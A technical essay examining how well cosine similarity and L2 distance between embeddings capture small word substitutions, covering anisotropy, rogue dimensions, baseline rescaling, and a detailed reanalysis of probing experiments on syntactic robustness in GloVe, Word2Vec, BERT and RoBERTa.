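A crucial word can have little effect on the cosine similarity between long sentences. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two versions of a 44-word sentence about Fulbright grants, one saying that funding "may be available" and the other that it "may very well be available". Their embeddings from SONAR, a sentence encoder, have a cosine of 0.96. Negating one of the sentences gives 0.98, so by this measure the negation is a smaller change than the added emphasis. This is a single example, but a similarity limit is supposed to catch this kind of edit.

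### Synonyms and random words

If averaging hides small edits, a harmless replacement should be hard to tell from a damaging one. Qureshi, Rice and Wolpert (2026), in *Distance-to-Distance Ratio*, tested this on 500 excerpts from *Dracula* and *The Hacker Crackdown*, with a mean length of 45.6 words. They replaced one, two or three words in each excerpt with synonyms, then made a second version using random words instead. In "Police treasure good relations with the business community", the synonym version has "right relations" and the random version has "than relations". The random version is ungrammatical, so a measure that responds to either meaning or grammar should separate the two.

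Cosine similarity between averaged vectors from a GPT-style model barely distinguished synonym replacements from random-word replacements. When one word was replaced, the earth mover's distance between the two sets of 500 scores was about 6 × 10⁻⁵. This distance is the average gap between scores of the same rank after sorting each set. Another common way to represent a whole text is to use the vector of a marker at its end, which gave an even smaller distance of 3 × 10⁻⁶.

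The averaging formula may explain why the gap was so small. Timkey and van Schijndel found an average cosine of 0.885 between random words in GPT-2's last layer. With that value for a and c, one unrelated word in a 46-word excerpt lowers the cosine by only about 0.00006. This estimate ignores any changes in the other words' vectors, and the model in the experiment may have had a different average, but one should still expect a tiny gap.

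Qureshi and his co-authors propose a different score, which compares the two texts token by token, a token being a word or part of a word. They first scale each token's vector to length one and find its L2 distance from the token in the same position in the other text. They do this for the context-free vectors that enter the model and again for the contextual vectors that leave it. The score is

distance-to-distance ratio = largest token distance before the model / largest token distance after it

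The ratio is the distance between the original word and its replacement before the model processes them, divided by the largest distance afterwards. If the distance before is 1.2, a largest distance of 0.6 afterwards gives a ratio of 2, and 1.0 gives a ratio of 1.2. Synonyms should have higher ratios than random words. The model is expected to bring a synonym closer to the original, because the two have the same function in context, but to keep a random word apart.

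With this score, the earth mover's distance between synonyms and random words was 0.62 for one edit, 0.34 for two and 0.28 for three. The first figure is about 10,000 times the one for averaged vectors, but the two can't be meaningfully compared because earth mover's distance is in the units of the scores themselves. Cosines between long, nearly identical texts all lie close to 1, while the ratio has no upper limit. Multiplying every ratio by ten would multiply the earth mover's distance by ten without making synonyms any easier to recognise. Qureshi and colleagues say they interpret each value only within its own method's scale, but they also conclude that their ratio outperforms the other methods.

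They also report a unitless measure, the correlation between an excerpt's synonym score and its random-word score. For one edit, it was 0.94 with averaged vectors and 0.47 with the ratio. A high correlation means that the score depends mostly on the excerpt, and length is an obvious reason, since the excerpts ranged from 13 to 122 words. However, a low correlation does not show that a score separates synonyms from random words, because two sets of pure noise would also have a correlation near zero. A better comparison would count how often the synonym version of an excerpt scores higher than the random-word version. Guessing would give 50%, and a perfect measure would give 100%.

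The ratio still has the advantage of using the largest token distance rather than an average, so unchanged words cannot dilute the edit. It is less clear that dividing one distance by the other helps, because the experiment did not test the largest distance after the model on its own, which might have worked just as well. The ratio also needs two texts with the same number of tokens, so it cannot score an inserted or deleted word.

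### How one coordinate can dominate

The average cosine between unrelated words ranges from 0.104 in GloVe to 0.885 in GPT-2's last layer. A high average means that the vectors crowd into a few directions, which is called anisotropy. A single large coordinate is enough to cause it.

Suppose every sentence vector has the same large number K in one coordinate, while its other coordinates form a vector of length s. If the cosine between the other coordinates of two sentences is q, the full cosine is

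(K² + s²q) / (K² + s²)

The larger K is, the closer this gets to 1, whatever the value of q:

| Cosine of the other coordinates (q) | Full cosine, K = 3s | Full cosine, K = 10s | L2 distance, any K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.995 | s |
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.990 | 1.41s |

Suppose all embeddings share a constant coordinate K, and the rest of each vector has length s. When K = 10s, a perturbation can rotate the rest of the vector by 60 degrees and still leave a cosine similarity of 0.995. L2 distance does not depend on K, because subtracting one vector from the other cancels the shared coordinate. Scaling the vectors to length one first removes this advantage, because L2 distance then depends only on the cosine.

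L2 distance has its own weakness when the large coordinate varies. Suppose it is 100 in one sentence and 110 in the other, with s = 10 and q = 0.9. The large coordinate then adds 100 to the squared distance and all the others together add 20, so the L2 distance mostly measures a single coordinate.

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured anisotropy in BERT, GPT-2 and the older model ELMo by comparing random words at each layer. The average cosine was above zero in every layer after the input, and it was generally higher in later layers. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 from the second layer to the eighth, then rose to nearly 1 in the last. Ethayarajh pointed out that if vectors are evenly spread, a cosine of 0.95 between two uses of a word means that context has hardly changed it, but if random words average 0.99, the same score means that the two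 uses are less alike than two random words. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted a separate baseline for each layer.

Timkey and van Schijndel traced the effect to individual coordinates. The cosine of u and v is a sum with one term for each coordinate, uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖‖v‖), so they calculated how much each coordinate contributed for 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In GPT-2's last layer, one of the 768 coordinates supplied 76% of the average cosine. In two layers of XLNet, another language model, one coordinate supplied more than 99%. In XLNet's last layer, the leading coordinate averaged 180, while the others averaged close to zero with a standard deviation of 0.77. They called such coordinates rogue dimensions.

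A rogue dimension that is large but constant raises every cosine without necessarily changing which pairs are most alike. To test whether the ranking of pairs also depended on rogue dimensions, they removed the leading ones and correlated the new scores with the original ones. For cosine, they removed the dimensions that contributed most to it, and for L2 distance, those that varied most. The table gives the share of the variation in the original scores that the remaining dimensions explained.

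| Layer | Coordinates removed | Cosine | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, layer 11 | 1 | 5% | 43% |
| BERT, layer 12 | 1 | 21% | 99% |
| GPT-2, layer 9 | 3 | 49% | 0.2% |

L2 distance was much more reliable than cosine similarity in BERT's last layer but much less reliable in GPT-2's ninth layer. Neither measure is more reliable in general, and a result for one layer may not apply to another.

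These coordinates often have little effect on the model's predictions, which hardly changed when Timkey and van Schijndel set them to zero in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet. Many of the coordinates responded mainly to full stops or to the first token of the text. An edit that turns a comma into a full stop could therefore move the score for reasons unrelated to its effect on the rest of the sentence.

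Their preferred remedy was to standardise each coordinate by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. Cosines between standardised vectors matched human ratings of word similarity better in almost every layer. Subtracting the average alone was less reliable, because it leaves a highly variable coordinate as variable as before.

Subtracting the average vector can also hide an uneven spread. *IsoScore* (2021) shows that the average cosine of random pairs mainly reflects where the cloud of vectors is centred, and that centring the cloud on zero makes it look evenly spread by this measure, whatever its shape. For example, if all the vectors lie on one line through zero, half pointing each way, their cosines are all 1 or −1 and average about 0, even though the vectors span only one dimension.

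Subtracting the average vector and scaling the results to length one can also distort comparisons, as Liu and Shu found with 293 short stories from an experiment on AI-assisted writing. The original study had found that stories whose writers received an AI idea were more alike, but after these two steps the same stories appeared less alike. The AI-assisted stories were closer to the average, so subtracting it left them with short vectors, and scaling those up magnified small differences. The same distortion could affect a perturbation that moves an unusual sentence towards the average.

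### Does another measure do better?

Parupudi's comparison of 19 similarity measures classed an encoder as anisotropic, or crowded, if a single coordinate held more than 1% of the total variance. Six of the 19 encoders show the range:

| Encoder | Average cosine of random pairs | Variance in the largest coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.996 | 41.1% |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.954 | 8.4% |
| BERT-base | 0.549 | 1.5% |
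| E5-large | 0.696 | 0.2% |
| all-MiniLM-L6 | 0.018 | 0.4% |
| all-mpnet-base | 0.016 | 0.3% |

On the ten well-spread encoders, the best alternative improved on cosine's rank correlation by only 0.001 on average. On the crowded encoders, five alternatives did better than cosine, but L2 distance did not. A rank-based measure gained 0.053, and four measures related to L1 distance gained between 0.028 and 0.051.

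The measures that did well limit the influence of a single large coordinate. L1 distance adds up absolute differences, while L2 is based on their squares. If one coordinate differs by 10 and a hundred others differ by 1, the large one accounts for 9% of the L1 distance but half of the squared L2 distance. The rank-based measure replaces each number with its rank within the vector, so the largest value counts the same whether it is 5 or 180.

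To test whether the leading directions were the cause, Parupudi removed them and scored the pairs again. On crowded encoders, removing one direction cut the best alternative's advantage over cosine by 38%, and removing ten cut it by 87%. Cosine's correlation with the labels rose from 0.324 to 0.417. Removing ten random directions cut the advantage by only 10%, so the improvement did not come simply from having fewer dimensions. This is good evidence that the leading directions weaken cosine on crowded encoders, although removing them also removes any other information they hold. On the well-spread encoders, removing the leading directions made cosine slightly worse.

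A model can have a high baseline similarity and still rank sentence pairs well. In E5-large, random pairs have an average cosine similarity of 0.696, higher than in BERT, but the variance is well spread across dimensions and cosine ranks sentence pairs about as well as any alternative. Someone using E5-large needs to know the baseline but has no reason to switch measures. With GPT-2, both the cosine values and the ranking are unreliable.

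The labels concerned meaning, so these gains may not extend to changes in grammar. The study also did not test whether the leading directions encode syntactic information. If they do, removing them would make the score less sensitive to the grammatical changes that matter here.

### Comparing a score with a baseline

The same cosine can indicate different degrees of similarity in different encoders. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) tested six encoders on the same 1,379 sentence pairs, which people had rated for similarity. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.763 out of 1 in one encoder and 0.189 in another. A minimum cosine of 0.8 accepted 17.5% of the pairs with one encoder and 84.5% with another, though all six ranked the pairs about equally well.

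The same problem can inflate evaluation scores. *RECOM* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026) compared language models' answers to Reddit questions with the replies people had posted, using BERTScore, which compares two texts through the cosines between their words' contextual vectors. The average scores were between 85.3% and 86.6%. Pairing each question's replies with an answer to a different question lowered the scores by only 1 to 3 points.

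A simple correction is to measure how far the score lies between the random baseline and a perfect match. *BERTScore* (2019) uses

rescaled score = (s − b) / (1 − b)

where s is the raw score and b is the average score of a million random sentence pairs, calculated separately for each model and language. A cosine of 0.98 remains 0.98 with all-MiniLM-L6, where b is 0.018. With GPT-2, where b is 0.996, it becomes −4, which means that the two sentences are less alike than an average random pair.

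Rescaling also simplifies the formula for averaged vectors. If the replacement words are unrelated to the originals and b comes from random sentences of the same length, the common cosine a drops out and the rescaled score is exactly 1 − τ/l, the share of words that the attacker did not change. In the GloVe example, the rescaled score is 0.90 for two changed words in 20 and 0.95 for two in 40, the same as for joined vectors with c = 0. Longer sentences therefore still score higher for the same edit.

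The average alone does not show how unusual a score is, because random pairs may cluster tightly around it or vary widely. A percentile accounts for this spread. *Taken by Surprise* (Bachlechner, Martone and Schillo, 2023) defines a "surprise score" as the probability that a random member of a reference set is less similar to a given item than the observed one is. In one encoder, "dog" has a cosine of 0.850 with "potato" and 0.849 with "Alsatian", but "potato" averages 0.805 with the words in a dictionary and "Alsatian" averages 0.770. The surprise score with "dog" is therefore higher for "Alsatian" (100.0) than for "potato" (98.7).

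To apply this to a perturbation, choose a few thousand sentences of about the same length as the original and from the same kind of text. Compute the cosine between the original and each of them, using the same model, layer and pooling as for the perturbed version. The percentile is the share of these cosines that are lower than the perturbed sentence's cosine. If the cosines roughly follow a normal distribution, their mean and standard deviation give an estimate. The table shows how a perturbed sentence with a cosine of 0.97 would fare in three imaginary models:

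| Mean cosine of random pairs | Standard deviation | Distance of 0.97 from the mean | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.10 | 5.7 standard deviations above | Over 99.9 |
| 0.95 | 0.01 | 2 above | 97.7 |
| 0.98 | 0.005 | 2 below | 2.3 |

The normal estimate is least reliable when the mean is close to 1, because no cosine can exceed 1 and the distribution is likely to be lopsided. Counting avoids this problem, but with 1,000 random sentences it cannot distinguish percentiles less than 0.1 apart.

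L2 distance works the same way, using the share of random sentences that are further away. For vectors of length one, the two percentiles are identical. Percentiles would also have allowed a fair comparison between cosine and the distance-to-distance ratio.

Rescaling a measure, or converting it to a percentile calculated for one original sentence, cannot change how it ranks that sentence's variants. Tacheny's method also preserves the ranking, because it fits an increasing curve from each encoder's cosines to human ratings. The curves made the six encoders agree much more closely, but the calibrated values no longer matched human ratings on two datasets whose raters had different instructions. Ratings of meaning would be even less reliable for judging grammar.

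Percentiles based on random pairs may also barely distinguish one small edit from another. A sentence with one changed word shares all its other words with the original, so it will usually be closer than any unrelated sentence. Most small edits would therefore land near the 100th percentile, whether they preserve the grammar or ruin it. A more demanding reference set would put random words in the same position of the same sentence, like the control words in *How Perturbations Propagate*. This keeps sentence length and the number of edits constant. If only 60% of these random versions were farther from "good relations" than "right relations" was, the synonym would have moved the embedding almost as much as a typical random word, even with a cosine of 0.999.

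## Measured distance against syntactic performance: the 2022–2023 experiment

La Malfa and colleagues tested whether sentences with close embeddings receive the same syntactic judgements in a real model, which formulas alone cannot show. They replaced words in sentences whose dependency trees were known, then measured how far the embeddings moved and how much worse probes did at recovering the syntax. They released a first version in November 2022 and a final one in June 2023, which differ in the number of words replaced and the layers examined. Both versions used GloVe, Word2Vec, BERT and RoBERTa, which date from 2013 to 2019, so the results are not direct evidence about current large language models.

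### Two definitions of robustness

Write ψ(s) for the representation of a sentence s, and s′ for a variant of s with some words replaced. A representation is ε-robust if even the farthest variant stays within a distance ε of its original:

max dist(ψ(s), ψ(s′)) < ε

The maximum runs over all the sentences and variants in the test. This definition concerns only distance, so a representation can satisfy it without encoding any grammar. For example, if a model gave every sentence the same vector, all the distances would be zero.

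Syntactic robustness, defined earlier, adds the probing tasks. With a tolerance tᵢ for each task i, the condition is

if dist(ψ(s), ψ(s′)) < ε, then the difference in performance on task i is less than tᵢ, for every i

This claim, that a short distance guarantees a stable judgement, is closer to what a test of smallness needs, but it still depends on the units of distance. Multiplying every embedding by 0.01 makes every L2 distance a hundred times smaller, yet a linear probe can give exactly the same answers with weights a hundred times larger. This rescaling doesn't change cosine similarity, although a large coordinate shared by the embeddings can.

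A single ε also can't work for several models. In the 2022 results, replacing one word moved Word2Vec representations by an average L2 distance of 0.004 and those from one layer of BERT by 0.043. With ε at 0.01, the condition would apply to the typical Word2Vec variant but not to the typical BERT variant. La Malfa and colleagues report average distances and average drops in performance, which can show that a representation is fragile but can't prove that it is robust, because the definition covers every pair of sentences.

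### Three ways of replacing words

The main method takes replacements from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. A replacement must be the same part of speech as the original word, and the 2023 version also uses an automatic parser to compare the syntax trees of the original and altered sentences. The replacement may change the meaning because the study concerns grammar, so "Can't anyone service you?" is acceptable.

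For comparison, a language model proposes words that fit the context but need not keep the word class. The 2022 version uses BERT, which fills in hidden words, and the 2023 version uses GPT-2. The 2023 version also has a baseline that inserts random words.

La Malfa and colleagues checked the three methods with the Stanza parser. The WordNet replacements hardly changed the parse trees, but the other two methods changed them noticeably, so only the WordNet results are good evidence about syntax-preserving substitutions. If a random replacement turns a verb into a noun, the correct tree may change, and a probe that gives a different answer may be right.

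Even the WordNet variants may not have the original tree. The 2023 procedure, as printed, stops improving the match between the two parses once τ words have changed, so it can return a variant whose tree is only similar to the original. It also relies on the parser to handle odd sentences correctly.

### Corpora, tasks and probes

The sentences come from six English corpora, labelled TED, En-Universal, EWT, GUM, LinES and PUD. All six use the Universal Dependencies format, which records each word's part of speech and its place in the dependency tree. La Malfa and colleagues cut longer sentences to 20 words and padded shorter ones to the same length.

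The probes rebuild the tree, classify the words, find the root and estimate the tree's depth, as described earlier. Besides UUAS, the tree task has a "same distance ratio", the share of word pairs whose distance in the tree the probe predicts exactly. For word classes, the tables give the number of additional words the probe gets wrong rather than a percentage.

The embeddings were frozen while the probe was trained, as is usual with probes. An additional experiment fine-tuned BERT on film-review sentiment. BERT's tree scores declined during fine-tuning but did not collapse, even when it had overfitted the reviews.

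These probes are much larger than Hewitt and Manning's. The 2022 version describes three-layer networks with around 10 million parameters, while a structural probe on BERT's 768-number word vectors needs at most about 590,000. The larger probes also take the joined vectors of all 20 positions and produce the whole answer at once, so any number in the input can affect the answer for any word, whereas Hewitt and Manning's probe applies one transformation to each word's vector separately.

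### How the averages were calculated

The researchers measure distance and the drop in the probe's performance separately. For distance, they generate k variants of each sentence, keep the largest distance from the original (or the lowest cosine similarity), and average these values over the sentences. For performance, they generate k variants again, keep the largest drop, and average those drops.

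The farthest variant may not be the most damaging one. If both came from the same k variants, the most damaging one would be no farther away than the reported distance and might be closer, which strengthens the claim that close variants can do harm. But the two numbers in a table row may describe different sentences, which weakens any conclusion about whether distance predicts harm.

Keeping the worst drop also inflates the measured damage. Suppose each variant is equally likely to raise or lower a probe's score by 0.1, so replacement does no harm on average. The printed procedure starts from zero and ignores improvements, so it would still give an average drop of 0.05 with one variant per sentence and 0.097 with five. Noise could account for part of each drop in the actual experiment, though probably not all of it.

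This procedure, as printed, can never return a negative average, but a few of the reported drops in rank correlation are negative, so those figures cannot have come from it. A likely reason is that the correlation for tree depth compares many sentences, so it has to be calculated over a whole corpus rather than sentence by sentence.

### Results for one replaced word

The 2022 version gives the results of replacing a single word with one from WordNet. The drops are absolute, so 0.359 means UUAS fell by 35.9 percentage points.

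| Representation | L2 distance | Cosine similarity | Drop in UUAS | Drop in root accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.0240 | 0.927 | 0.359 | 0.529 |
| Word2Vec | 0.0040 | 0.925 | 0.236 | 0.621 |
| BERT, layer 5 | 0.0434 | 0.923 | 0.446 | 0.523 |
| BERT, layer 9 | 0.0397 | 0.936 | 0.459 | 0.617 |
| RoBERTa, layer 5 | 0.0335 | 0.969 | 0.409 | 0.545 |
| RoBERTa, layer 9 | 0.0232 | 0.981 | 0.416 | 0.497 |

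RoBERTa's ninth layer had the highest cosine similarity, 0.981, but its probe lost 42 points of UUAS and 50 points of root accuracy. GloVe's cosine similarity was lower, at 0.927, and its UUAS fell less.

The drops are large. The BERT probes scored about 0.7 on the original sentences, so a fall of 0.45 leaves them at about 0.25. A random tree over l words gets 2/l of the links right on average, or 20% for ten words. Linking each word to its neighbour scored 48.9% in Hewitt and Manning's tests on newspaper sentences. After one replacement, the probe therefore seems to do worse than the neighbour rule, which ignores what the words are.

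La Malfa and colleagues conclude that linguistic representations are brittle even to "local" perturbations, meaning those that stay close to the original in embedding space. The probes' scores clearly show brittleness, but it is less clear that the perturbations are local. A cosine similarity of 0.925 corresponds to a displacement of 39% of the vector's length, and even 0.981 corresponds to 19%. The L2 distances look tiny only because of their units. Judging closeness would require knowing the distance between unrelated sentences in the same representation. The study uses unrelated sentences as a reference for its parse trees, but its tables of embedding distances don't include them.

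In the 2022 results, BERT's replacements produced a larger L2 distance than WordNet's in all six representations, and a larger drop in UUAS in five of them. The increases were not proportional, however. In RoBERTa's fifth layer, the L2 distance rose by 57%, from 0.0335 to 0.0526, while the drop in UUAS rose by 19%, from 0.409 to 0.487.

The two measures disagreed for Word2Vec and for BERT's ninth layer, where BERT's replacements were farther from the original by L2 distance but closer by cosine similarity. In Word2Vec they did slightly more damage, as L2 distance would suggest, and in BERT's ninth layer slightly less, as cosine similarity would suggest. These differences in damage are smaller than the variation between corpora, so they do not favour either measure.

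### Results for two replaced words

The 2023 version allows two replacements per sentence (τ = 2) and adds the last layers of BERT and RoBERTa, for a total of eight representations. In RoBERTa's last layer, WordNet replacements gave a cosine similarity of 0.9835 and an L2 distance of 0.0103, but the probe's UUAS still fell by 0.175 and its root accuracy by 0.529.

Random words had these effects:

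| Representation | L2 distance | Cosine similarity | Drop in UUAS | Drop in root accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.0427 | 0.816 | 0.282 | 0.485 |
| Word2Vec | 0.0059 | 0.861 | 0.139 | 0.612 |
| BERT, last layer | 0.0538 | 0.740 | 0.179 | 0.547 |
| BERT, fifth from last | 0.0731 | 0.806 | 0.260 | 0.647 |
| BERT, ninth from last | 0.0669 | 0.838 | 0.283 | 0.646 |
| RoBERTa, last layer | 0.0211 | 0.952 | 0.195 | 0.556 |
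| RoBERTa, fifth from last | 0.0539 | 0.930 | 0.230 | 0.546 |
| RoBERTa, ninth from last | 0.0375 | 0.955 | 0.237 | 0.556 |

BERT's last layer has the lowest cosine similarity of the eight representations but the second-smallest drop in UUAS. Word2Vec has the smallest L2 distance and the smallest drop in UUAS, but the third-largest drop in root accuracy. The representation that looks most fragile therefore depends on the distance measure and the task.

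In RoBERTa's last layer, the WordNet variants were about half as far from the original as the random-word variants by L2 distance, and about a third as far by cosine distance. Yet they reduced syntactic performance almost as much. UUAS fell by 0.175, compared with 0.195 for the random-word variants, and root accuracy fell by 0.529, compared with 0.556. This comparison calls for caution because the caption for the random-word results specifies linear probes, so the two sets of drops may come from different kinds of probe.

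Cosine similarity also fails to separate the types of replacement across models. Random replacements had an average cosine of 0.952 in RoBERTa's last layer, while syntax-preserving replacements averaged 0.899 in BERT. A minimum cosine of 0.93 would therefore accept the average random replacement in RoBERTa and reject the average syntax-preserving one in BERT. Anisotropy is a likely cause, since random sentence pairs had much higher cosines in RoBERTa than in BERT in Parupudi's tests, although those tests used one pooled vector per sentence rather than joined word vectors.

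For GloVe, the share of words replaced may account for most of the cosine score. Timkey and van Schijndel found an average cosine of 0.104 between random GloVe words. If each replacement has that cosine with the original word, the formula for joined vectors, which uses no information about grammar, gives 0.82 for two replacements in a ten-word sentence. The observed value is 0.816.

### Does distance predict damage?

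If a distance measured the harm done to grammar, representations that moved farther should lose more UUAS. The paper does not report rank correlations, but the published averages are enough to calculate them and test this. A correlation of 1 means that the representations rank in the same order on both quantities, and −1 means that the order is reversed.

| Quantities compared | WordNet, one word (6 representations) | WordNet, two words (8) | Random, two words (8) |
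|---|---|---|---|
| L2 distance and drop in UUAS | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Cosine distance and drop in UUAS | −0.14 | −0.24 | 0.12 |
| L2 distance and cosine distance | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.52 |

L2 distance looks much better than cosine distance here, but eight points are too few to confirm it. Eight pairs of unrelated numbers will show a correlation of at least 0.74, positive or negative, about one time in twenty. The points are also not independent, because six of them come from layers of just two models. The three columns share most of their representations, so their agreement adds little evidence.

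Much of the apparent success of L2 distance comes from Word2Vec. Without it, the correlation for random words falls from 0.62 to 0.43. Word2Vec's UUAS may have dropped little because its probes already scored lowest on the original sentences. Comparisons between corpora have the same problem. In the 2022 version, the tree scores fell most on EWT, where they had been highest. La Malfa and colleagues suggest that robustness may be at odds with performance, but a simpler explanation is that higher scores have more room to drop. Dividing each drop by the score on the original sentences would make the comparisons fairer.

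The results for root accuracy are different. For random words, the drop in accuracy has a rank correlation of 0.26 with L2 distance and 0.05 with cosine distance. For one WordNet replacement, the correlation with L2 distance is −0.20.

### The unexplained scale of L2 distance

Word2Vec's L2 distances are far smaller than those of the other representations, but its cosine similarities are not unusual. In the two-word WordNet results, it is the least disturbed of the eight representations by L2 distance but the second most disturbed by cosine similarity.

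The conversion formula for vectors of equal length explains most of this. Dividing an L2 distance by √(2(1 − cosine similarity)) gives the vector length at which the two scores would be consistent. The result is approximate because the scores are averages and the variant farthest by L2 distance may not be the farthest by cosine similarity.

| Representation | WordNet, one word | BERT's predictions, one word | Random, two words |
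|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.063 | 0.062 | 0.070 |
| Word2Vec | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| BERT, layer 5 | 0.110 | 0.114 | 0.117 |
| BERT, layer 9 | 0.111 | 0.140 | 0.118 |
| RoBERTa, layer 5 | 0.134 | 0.110 | 0.144 |
| RoBERTa, layer 9 | 0.119 | 0.124 | 0.125 |

(The 2022 version calls these the fifth and ninth hidden layers, while the 2023 version counts them from the end. The similar lengths suggest that they are the same layers.)

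Each representation's vectors have roughly the same length, whatever the replacement. In the random-word results, the implied lengths of the eight representations range from 0.011 to 0.144, a factor of 13, while displacement as a share of length varies only by a factor of 2.4. Ranking the representations by L2 distance therefore largely ranks them by length. This is clearest for GloVe and Word2Vec, which had almost the same cosine similarity after one WordNet replacement (0.927 and 0.925), although GloVe's L2 distance was six times as large.

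The lengths are suspiciously small, since a joined BERT representation has thousands of coordinates and would normally be far longer than 0.1. The published L2 distances have probably been divided by something, but the paper does not give the scaling. If, for example, each distance was divided by the number of coordinates in a word vector (300 for GloVe and Word2Vec, 768 for BERT and RoBERTa), undoing that division alone would lower the correlation between L2 distance and the drop in UUAS for random words from 0.62 to 0.48.

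The scale does not matter for comparisons within a single representation, because it multiplies every distance by the same factor. The L2 figures are more reliable for these comparisons than for others.

### Replacing more words

La Malfa and colleagues also varied the perturbation budget τ, using values of 1, 5 and 10 in the 2022 version. As τ increases, L2 distance rises and cosine similarity falls in every representation. Both measures therefore respond to the size of an edit, though the joined-vector formulas already predict this for context-free vectors.

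Most of the damage to probe scores appears with the first replaced word, and further replacements add little. Two variants of a sentence can therefore lie at very different distances from the original and have similarly poor scores. This may be partly because the scores are already close to the level of guessing after one replacement, which leaves them little room to fall further. Choosing typical variants instead of the worst of k might show a more gradual decline.

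L2 distance grows much less with τ in Word2Vec than in GloVe. La Malfa and colleagues take this as a sign that words in Word2Vec lie very close together. But the implied length of Word2Vec's vectors is about a sixth of that of GloVe's, which would produce the same pattern even if the vectors' directions were equally spread out in both.

### The same distance with a different probe

The 2022 version repeats the one-word WordNet test with probes that use ReLU, a step that replaces negative numbers with zero and lets a network learn more than a linear relationship. The embeddings did not change, so the L2 distances and cosine similarities are identical in the two tests. The damage is not:

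| Representation | Drop in UUAS, linear | Drop in UUAS, ReLU | Extra words misclassified, linear | Extra words misclassified, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.359 | 0.300 | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| Word2Vec | 0.236 | 0.142 | 7.3 | 6.7 |
| BERT, layer 5 | 0.446 | 0.330 | 8.0 | 0.8 |
| BERT, layer 9 | 0.459 | 0.282 | 8.5 | 1.0 |
| RoBERTa, layer 5 | 0.409 | 0.359 | 8.0 | 0.8 |
| RoBERTa, layer 9 | 0.416 | 0.292 | 8.2 | 1.5 |

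With BERT's fifth layer, replacing one word caused the linear probe to misclassify eight more words and the ReLU probe fewer than one more. The ReLU figures for BERT and RoBERTa vary widely between corpora, but the gap between the probes is still large. The distance between embeddings is the same for both probes, so no distance measure could predict both results. At best, it could predict the number of additional errors for a particular probe.

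GloVe is context-free, so replacing one word leaves all the other vectors unchanged. Yet the linear probe misclassified the word class of eight more words, at least seven of which must have had unchanged embeddings. The probe takes all the positions as input together, so one changed vector affected its predictions for other words. For GloVe and Word2Vec, then, most of the lost accuracy cannot come from a loss of information in the misclassified words' embeddings. The tables do not support the same conclusion for BERT and RoBERTa, because replacing one word can also change their vectors for the other words.

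In the tree task, the linear probe's UUAS on BERT's ninth layer fell by 0.459, but the rank correlation between its predicted and true distances fell by only 0.002. La Malfa and colleagues argue that rank correlation is a poor test of robustness, and give an example of two different four-word trees with a correlation of 0.65. They also found that replacements shift the predicted distances towards negative values, by amounts that vary from word to word.

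Hewitt and Manning's method builds a tree from the order of the predicted distances, so lowering them all by the same amount would not change the tree. A collapse in UUAS is therefore surprising if the order is almost intact. The UUAS calculation may depend on the exact predicted values, so a shift could break links that the order still supports. Alternatively, the padded positions may keep the correlation artificially high. Recomputing UUAS from the released predictions would show which explanation is right.

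The results for counter-fitted GloVe vectors are best left aside. In the 2023 version, the drops for WordNet replacements are identical to those for GPT-2 replacements, including the typing errors, although the distances differ. The same drops appear in the 2022 version for one replaced word, whereas the later tables specify two. At least two of these three sets of drops must be misprinted, and it is unclear which.

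### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on newer models, measuring both distances and probe scores for the same pairs of sentences. One reason may be that research methods have changed. In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed 337 articles, from a search that ended in July 2025, on the syntactic abilities of transformers, the family of models that includes BERT and GPT-2. BERT and its variants supplied 58% of the results, but the number of probing studies on models of BERT's type fell from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023.

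*Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* (2023) has a similar design. It uses nonce sentences, which replace the original words but keep the grammatical structure, and extracts their trees with a probe called DepProbe. DepProbe predicts the root, then repeatedly attaches the word closest to the part of the tree already built. Because it also predicts the direction and label of each link, it could detect changes that UUAS misses.

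Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, tested much larger models. They trained structural probes on the sixteenth layer of Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large, using EWT, one of the six corpora in the earlier study. The probes had more trouble recovering links between words far apart in the sentence or deep in the tree. In simple controlled sentences, putting two words between subject and verb lowered accuracy on that link by about 0.4. Word predictability had little effect.

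That last result is relevant to syntax-preserving substitutions because they can introduce words that are hard to predict, such as "service" in "Can't anyone service you?" If unpredictable words hardly affect a structural probe, the oddness of the substituted words alone is unlikely to explain drops as large as those in the 2022 tables. The evidence is indirect because Diego-Simón and colleagues compared different links across sentences, not a sentence with its altered version, and did not measure how far any embedding moved.

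Word replacement still affects newer models' output. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) tested 23 large language models on benchmarks that included MMLU, a set of exam questions, and SQuAD, a reading test. Replacing words with synonyms lowered the scores more than rearranging the syntax did. The scores measure correct answers, so they don't show whether the models misread the grammar of the altered questions or had trouble with the new words.

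## Why a small move can change the syntactic judgement

La Malfa and colleagues' probes lost much of their accuracy after word replacements that left the cosine similarity as high as 0.98. This can happen because a classifier is sensitive to movement in some directions but not others, while L2 distance measures only how far a vector has moved and cosine similarity only how far it has turned.

### The distance to a boundary

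The simplest classifier chooses between two answers, such as "noun" and "verb", by computing a weighted sum of the numbers in an embedding x:

f(x) = w·x + b

Here w is a list of weights, w·x is its inner product with x, and b is a constant. The answer is "noun" when f(x) is positive and "verb" when it is negative, so the points where f(x) = 0 form a flat boundary. Moving x by δ changes f by w·δ. For a move of a given length, the change is largest when δ lies along w, so the shortest move that reaches the boundary has length

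|f(x)| / ‖w‖

which is the margin, |f(x)|, divided by the length of w.

Suppose x has length 10, the boundary is 1 unit away, and w is at right angles to x. Moving x along w by slightly more than 1 unit flips the answer. The new vector has length of about √101, so its cosine with x is about 10/√101, or 0.995. A move of the same size at right angles to both x and w gives the same L2 distance and cosine but does not change f(x).

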